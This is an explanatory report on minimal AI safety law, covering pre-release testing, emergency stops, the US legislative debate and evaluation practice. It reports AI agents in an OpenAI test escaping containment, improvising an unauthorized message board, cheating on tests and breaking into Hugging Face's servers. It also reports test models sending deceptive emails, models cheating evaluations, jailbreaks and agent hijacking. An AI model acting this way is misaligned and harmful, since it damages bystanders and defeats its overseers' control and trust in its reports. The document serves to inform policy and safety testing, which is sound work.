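# Can basic testing and an emergency stop for advanced AI coexist with fast innovation?

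## What is a light-touch safety rule for advanced AI?

A light-touch safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) is a law that puts a few duties on the companies building the most capable systems and otherwise leaves them alone. Politicians use the phrase loosely, and it could describe very different laws. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican majority leader of the US Senate, urged a "light touch" in September 2026 while negotiating a bill that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the same words for legislation that would address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

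A light-touch safety rule, more precisely called a minimal rule, legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to do only two things: test a model before release and keep a working emergency stop. Companies still choose what to build, what data to use and how fast to develop it.

### The two duties

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the program performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone can run outside the developer's control. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Many frontier models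 now work as agents, which take actions, such as running code or using other software, with little human supervision.

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, troubling behaviour and weak safeguards before its release. A tester might check whether the model can break into a company's network, or whether a user can talk it out of refusing to help with a weapon. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm. The developer can run these tests itself or bring in an independent verifier, an outside body that checks safety practices or tests models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, by agreement with developers.

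The emergency stop, which the press usually calls a kill switch, is the technical ability to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a running model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, so there is no single red button. This works on computers the developer controls, but not on copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

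Even a law with only two short duties, testing and an emergency stop, leaves its drafters with several decisions. They must set a coverage threshold, the level of computing power, cost or revenue above which the rule applies. They must decide whether the rule covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. They must also decide what happens when a model fails a test. If the law requires only testing, a developer may release a model that failed. If the model must also pass, someone has to set the pass mark, and if a regulator must confirm the pass before release, the minimal rule becomes a licensing system.

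The emergency stop raises a similar difficulty, because being able to shut a model down is different from having to do so when an official orders it. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that his kill-switch bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way". By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

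### From no special law to a ban

The minimal rule sits in the middle of a range. The table orders the options by how much freedom a developer loses.

| Option | What the developer must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| No special law | Obey the general law, such as criminal law and product liability | The developer |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may agree to let outsiders test its models | The developer |
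| Published safety plans | Publish how it handles severe risks and, usually, report incidents | The developer |
| Minimal rule | Test before release and keep a working emergency stop | The developer, once it has tested |
| Prior approval | Satisfy a regulator before release | The regulator |
| Ban | Refrain from building the systems that the law describes | Nobody: the law has ruled release out |

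AI companies are subject to existing law even where no special AI law applies. President Donald Trump made this point in a September post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), writing that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the best-known intellectual case for this end of the range. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position as letting experimentation proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and leaving specific abuses to targeted law.

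Voluntary testing already happens. CAISI has agreements with most of the frontier companies to test their models before launch, according to a supportive opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The legal research group LawAI reports that in 2026 the White House also ordered a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to measure how good frontier models are at cyberattacks.

Several US states now require developers to publish safety plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft House bill would also require safety plans from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and would add audits by independent verifiers licensed by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.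 The introduced version would also override state laws on AI development for three years. This override, known as preemption, divides Congress about as sharply as the safety duties do.

Two proposals in Congress each cover half of a minimal safety rule. The AI Kill Switch Act covers the emergency stop. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

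Under prior approval, or licensing, nobody may release a model until a regulator permits it. This is usually compared to drug regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it. LawAI notes that senior Trump administration officials spoke of considering such a regime for frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and want to ban "superintelligence", which a summary of their bill defines partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Thierer and a colleague criticize the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

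Stricter rules do not necessarily make AI safer. A careful voluntary test can find more problems than a compulsory one that a company treats as paperwork.

### A common floor, or a gate

A rule's strictness is also separate from its fairness between companies. Suppose a law applied to any developer that spends more than $300 million on computing to train a model. The developer would have to run a public list of tests before selling access to the model, keep the results, and show once a year that it can take the model offline within an hour. A start-up that crosses the threshold next year would face the same minimum requirements as a large company that crossed it three years earlier.

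A second hypothetical law creates a council that licenses companies to train frontier models. It gives the first five licences to the firms already in the lead and seats those firms on the council, which judges whether a sixth applicant is "ready". Even if its tests were identical to those in the first law, this law would determine who may compete, because it gives discretion over newcomers to people with a reason to keep them out.

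Economists call the second outcome regulatory capture, and the charge has already been made in the American debate. In a September post, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a regulatory approval process that would supersede product liability, and friendly evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Sacks offered little evidence of these motives beyond the companies' market position and their ties to one evaluator.

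Informal arrangements can also put some companies at a disadvantage, because a company cannot prepare for a test it is not allowed to read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs complained about the rulebook being private after the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August to clarify how it would treat frontier models.

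### The Hugging Face incident

Until July 2026, much of this was a debate among specialists. That month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had turned down their safeguards to find the upper limit of their skill, and it ran them in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and, between July 10 and 12, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

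No human had directed the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents had improvised a message board without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found a right answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed that the grading software would require more, so the episode did not improve their scores.

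Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company disclosed the incident publicly two days later, calling it an ["unprecedented cyber incident"]. An OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp the significance, and testing resumed.

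OpenAI then shut down the research model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release, and restricted access to its weights. It delayed training runs for its frontier models, tightened its test environments and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own report. It called the incident a "warning shot". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (quoted in OpenAI, 2026).

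The episode is mixed evidence for the minimal rule. It showed that a frontier model can do real damage to a third party, which is the argument for having a rule. But the damage came during a test, from a model that was not heading for release, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented it. An emergency stop covering internal models could have helped, but only if someone at OpenAI had known to use it. The company's alert came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

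### The September calls for a slowdown

Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their employers followed, and on September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

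Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. The essay says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. The plan still goes well beyond a minimal rule, which places no limit on speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Musk qualified his agreement, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

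Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down on their own if they wished and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately to slow things down. Kennedy tried to pass the kill-switch bill on the Senate floor on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

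By early December Congress had passed none of the bills, but on September 29 Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, though its text leaves room for turning the measures into law later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a new model, Astra 6.1, because internal testing found that it fell short of safety standards. So a company can act on a bad test result without a law, at least when it is under public scrutiny.

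### The positions in dispute

Supporters of a narrow law say safeguards need not slow development. Thune believes Congress can act "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). MeriTalk reported in October that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat and co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, both oppose a slowdown and want developers to keep a kill switch.

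Others would wait until lawmakers understand the technology better. RedState reported that Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. Johnson, who has never used an AI chatbot, told reporters that Congress "is not the expert on this subject".

In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer warned a House subcommittee that overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local mandates could squeeze American developers from both sides. The argument is about many rules piling up, and it is less clear how far it shows that a single narrow rule would hurt innovation.

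Some think a minimal rule is far too weak. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach and wants strong federal standards with independent testing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* treats mandatory outside audits as the minimum and also calls for serious criminal and civil penalties.

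## Why require by law what leading AI companies say they already do?

The largest American AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, and several let the government test them before release. A law requiring tests would change little for companies that would run them anyway. It would matter for companies that have not volunteered, and for careful companies under pressure to cut testing because a rival is about to launch first. The debate over a mandate is largely about how common these two cases are and whether a law would handle them better than voluntary promises do.

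### How voluntary testing works now

The oldest part of the system is a set of agreements between CAISI and individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first two agreements, which were announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

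Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before handing it to CAISI, so that testers can measure its full abilities. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests can run in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so each developer decides what to do about a bad result. Outsiders learn little about this process. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

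On June 2, 2026, Trump added a second channel by signing Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works like this:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
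2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is optional for the developer. The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits the officials who carry out the order, but it does not prevent Congress from passing a testing law. The order is also narrow because its benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside it.

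An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed the ceremony over concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The postponement reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

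Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan, drawing on other reports and a person familiar with the White House briefing, wrote that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks. Nolan also wrote that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models appear to be excluded. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their own employees may have only limited access to the model during the review.

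In the September 29 accord on how companies govern themselves, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, according to Mascellino. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

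The accord goes further than a minimal rule in one respect, because monitoring during training covers models that a company never releases. But none of its four layers is an emergency stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one faced much harder checks. The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

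In practice the system has not been wholly voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the same month Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access and asked OpenAI to limit another to vetted partners. This gives developers a good reason to accept the government's next invitation.

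### How well companies have kept earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of public evidence that companies are keeping their commitments. It covers eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The paper divides these into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and scores each company on evidence the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

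The companies did best on promises that also helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

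A company with a zero here may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company has sensible reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. The average for all 16 companies also overstates the problem that a minimal rule would address. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%, and a rule for frontier models would apply mostly to companies like the first six. The stronger finding is that the White House designed the commitments without any way to check whether companies kept them.

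A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do on reaching them. In extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts sixteen companies that signed and four that joined later. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework as of November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere. Adoption was speeding up, though. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international scientific review, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks published or announced, more than half of them from 2025.

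The frameworks that do exist leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores rate documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply due to criteria that nobody could meet.

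Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company may relax its commitments when another does, they can all gradually lower their standards without anyone openly abandoning a promise.

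### A two-company example

Competition could lead a company to skip a test it thought worthwhile. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release similar models. Testing costs each company 2. If only one skips testing, it launches sooner and takes business worth 5 from the other. An untested model might also cause an accident that damages trust in the whole industry, so each company that skips testing imposes an expected loss of 2 on both companies.

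| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets −2, B gets −2 | A gets −9, B gets +3 |
| **A skips** | A gets +3, B gets −9 | A gets −4, B gets −4 |

Suppose A expects B to test. If A also tests, it pays 2 for the test, for a net of −2. If A skips, it gains 5 in business and bears an expected loss of 2 from its own untested model, for a net of +3. Now suppose A expects B to skip. If A tests, it pays 2 for the test, loses 5 in business and bears an expected loss of 2 from B's model, for a net of −9. If A also skips, neither company takes business from the other, and A bears an expected loss of 2 from each model, for a net of −4.

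Company A does better by skipping testing whether or not B tests, and the same is true for B. So both skip and each gets −4, even though each would get −2 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test doesn't solve it, because each company still comes out 5 ahead by breaking the promise. If a law reliably imposes a penalty of more than 5 for skipping, both companies will do better by testing, and both will end up better off than they were without the law.

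The result depends on the numbers, and it could realistically fail in several ways. The most encouraging is that customers might prefer tested products. Suppose a lone skipper loses business worth 1 to its tested rival, instead of gaining 5. A lone skipper and a lone tester now each get −3. Testing beats skipping whether the other company tests (−2 against −3) or skips (−3 against −4), so both companies test even without a law. A bank or a hospital might well prefer tested products. But customers must be able to tell a serious test from a superficial one, which is difficult when the results are secret.

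Liability could have the same effect if courts made a careless company pay enough. With the original business at stake, a company that skips testing would have to face an expected loss from its own model of more than 7, up from 2. The existing-law position, that ordinary liability already disciplines AI companies, is true only if liability raises the expected loss that much.

A mandate can also make things worse. If the tests miss the dangers, both companies pay 2 for testing and still face the full risk of accidents, which leaves them at −6 instead of −4. If testing costs more than 4, both would do better without it. And if a third developer outside the law's reach takes business worth more than 2 from each company while they test, as some worry a Chinese developer would, both end up worse off than if neither had tested.

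Real companies also compete repeatedly. A developer that releases a model every few months can respond to a rival's skipped test by skipping its own next one, and fear of that response can keep both testing, provided each can see what the other is doing. The accord's plan for regular meetings on standards might help with this. But the example counts only the two companies' losses. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, and once harm to bystanders is counted, society may want a test that both developers would choose to skip.

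### What each side can reasonably claim

Flexibility is the best argument for leaving testing voluntary. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 commitments worked out, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. This matters while testers are still learning how to run tests. In July 2026, Nolan reports, two models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and is now building new controls. A law that had fixed the test procedure a year earlier might have required developers to repeat the mistake. A law could avoid this by requiring a test without prescribing its details, but a vaguer requirement is easier to satisfy with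 a poor test.

Britain shows that a government can accept the case for outside testing without requiring it by law. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". He set up a public institute that tests models with the developers' cooperation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the institute for moving as quickly as a start-up. Labour then won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that ministers may have feared losing American investment. That fear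 should matter less in the United States, because the largest developers can hardly leave their home market.

A voluntary institute can do competent work on the models it receives, but it can do nothing about a model that a developer withholds. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the June order could leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. A mandate closes only the first gap, because Congress could still write one with narrow criteria and a short review.

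Legal requirements could both help and hinder innovation. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the order as a way of "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that slow rule-making could also hurt innovation by leaving businesses unsure what the government will require. A serious accident could hurt it far more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* cites the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power.

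Secrecy has made the voluntary system unpopular even with people who dislike regulation. Thierer called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants binding rules, complained that the administration was burying AI oversight inside the national security apparatus. A short published statute would not satisfy Thierer, but every developer could at least read the same requirements.

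Some of the companies want a mandate. Lau and colleagues report that Amodei responded to the June order by proposing compulsory third-party testing, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the voluntary commitments and the CAISI partnerships as building blocks for a national system. Sacks reads such requests as attempts to hobble competitors. The two-company example suggests a more innocent motive, that a company may be willing to test only if its rivals must test too. Both motives lead to the same public position, so the request alone doesn't show which one a company has. The details of the request are better evidence, particularly whether the company wants a say in judging its rivals.

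There is little direct evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory AI policies work better. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that both were too recent for anyone to have established their strengths and weaknesses. When nobody checks, companies have kept some of their promises and neglected others, but that record does not show how much safer they would have been under a law.

### The Senate's failed attempts

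In September 2026 senators tried several ways to replace the voluntary system. One group negotiated a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block releases goes well beyond a minimal rule. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

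Supporters of Kennedy's kill-switch bill tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a member objects. Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A coverage threshold would address Paul's concern about doctors, but not his broader objection to acting before Congress understands the subject. The two senators disagreed about whether acting too soon or delaying would be worse.

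Warner made his own attempt on September 29, with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the government 45 days of access to covered models, compared with up to 30 under Trump's order. The longer period gives testers more time to find problems but makes developers wait longer. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the attempt by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because one objection is enough to do that, the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

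Trump and the six companies signed their accord the same day, which gave opponents of a mandate a new example of the industry agreeing to police itself. Supporters could reply that the accord has no penalties and binds only the companies that signed it. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill but did not expect Congress to return until after the November 3 elections.

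## What would a basic safety test involve, and what can it find?

How much government testers could learn about a model in 30 or 45 days depends on how hard they test it and how much the developer lets them see.

### The steps of a test

Testers begin by choosing a few dangers, because nobody can check a general-purpose model for every possible harm. Outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, suggests leaving harms tied to a particular use, such as bias in hiring, to later checks. Testers should also decide which results would alarm them before they see any. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by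 Chinese and international experts, recommends setting such thresholds in advance for dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

Testers want to see everything the model can do, so they test it with reduced safeguards (as CAISI often does), connect it to software tools, and give it plenty of time and computing power. This is called elicitation. If testers do too little of it, the model will look safer than it is.

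Testers then set tasks that software can run and score in bulk. In October 2024 an Anthropic employee launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each instructed to break into a simulated target and steal data, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. One copy reported success within minutes. Testers need to check such reports against the target, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described cheating by frontier models in its own evaluations.

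Next, red-teamers turn the safeguards back on and try to get round them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI tricking a chatbot into sharing instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, then used a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused. Red-teamers especially look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still find a way round them on every system, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

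A model that answers a dangerous question may add little to what a search engine already offers. Researchers check this with a human uplift study, which measures how much more effective the model makes people at a task. One group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help, and another group attempts it without the model. Suppose 18 of 40 people (45%) succeed with the model and 12 of 40 (30%) succeed without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. A convincing study needs more people, and recruiting them takes longer than running an automated test.

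Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the findings. The developer can repair a flaw, add safeguards, restrict who may use the model or delay its release. Mint reported that Anthropic's policy in late 2024 was to delay any model that came close to giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon until the company could contain the risk.

### What recent tests found

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user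 on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI had studied the product's design before launch, but OpenAI writes that the team red-teamed the released version. A testing requirement that ended at release might therefore have missed the flaws.

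AISI meanwhile tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions with some protections removed, and the teams met weekly. AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes, stricter enforcement and some retraining, TMCnet reports. These accounts come from OpenAI, which was promoting voluntary testing at the time, but they describe specific faults that its own staff had missed.

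The most striking recent result came on December 1, 2026, from a test called Zero Energy. AISI had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, starting without login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. As recently as April, the notable result was that a model could finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

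Some features of the test made the models' task easier. A setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The developer's safeguards were also off. But a bigger budget, better software tools or a human guide might have produced stronger results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

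The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to fix software flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, it also warned that open-weight models would probably have comparable skills during 2027. So even if a test doesn't delay a release, it can be useful by giving potential victims time to prepare.

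### Who runs the tests

A developer can test a model earlier than anyone else and see more of it, including its training data and unfinished versions. But it loses money if a bad result delays a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, told Mint that companies without hard constraints can easily talk themselves into cutting tests short.

Government testers don't have that conflict of interest, but under voluntary agreements others can withdraw their access to models. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had finished a review. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

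Independent verifiers used to work mostly from outside, testing whatever model a company sent them. That began to change in October 2026, when Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors who would work inside that company. The terms of access vary considerably between these arrangements.

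| Assessor and company | What it examines | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; publishes without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six staff for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
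| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Selected versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

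CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data or the design of Anthropic's models, but may publicly dispute a redaction. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes most of OpenAI's terms with Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

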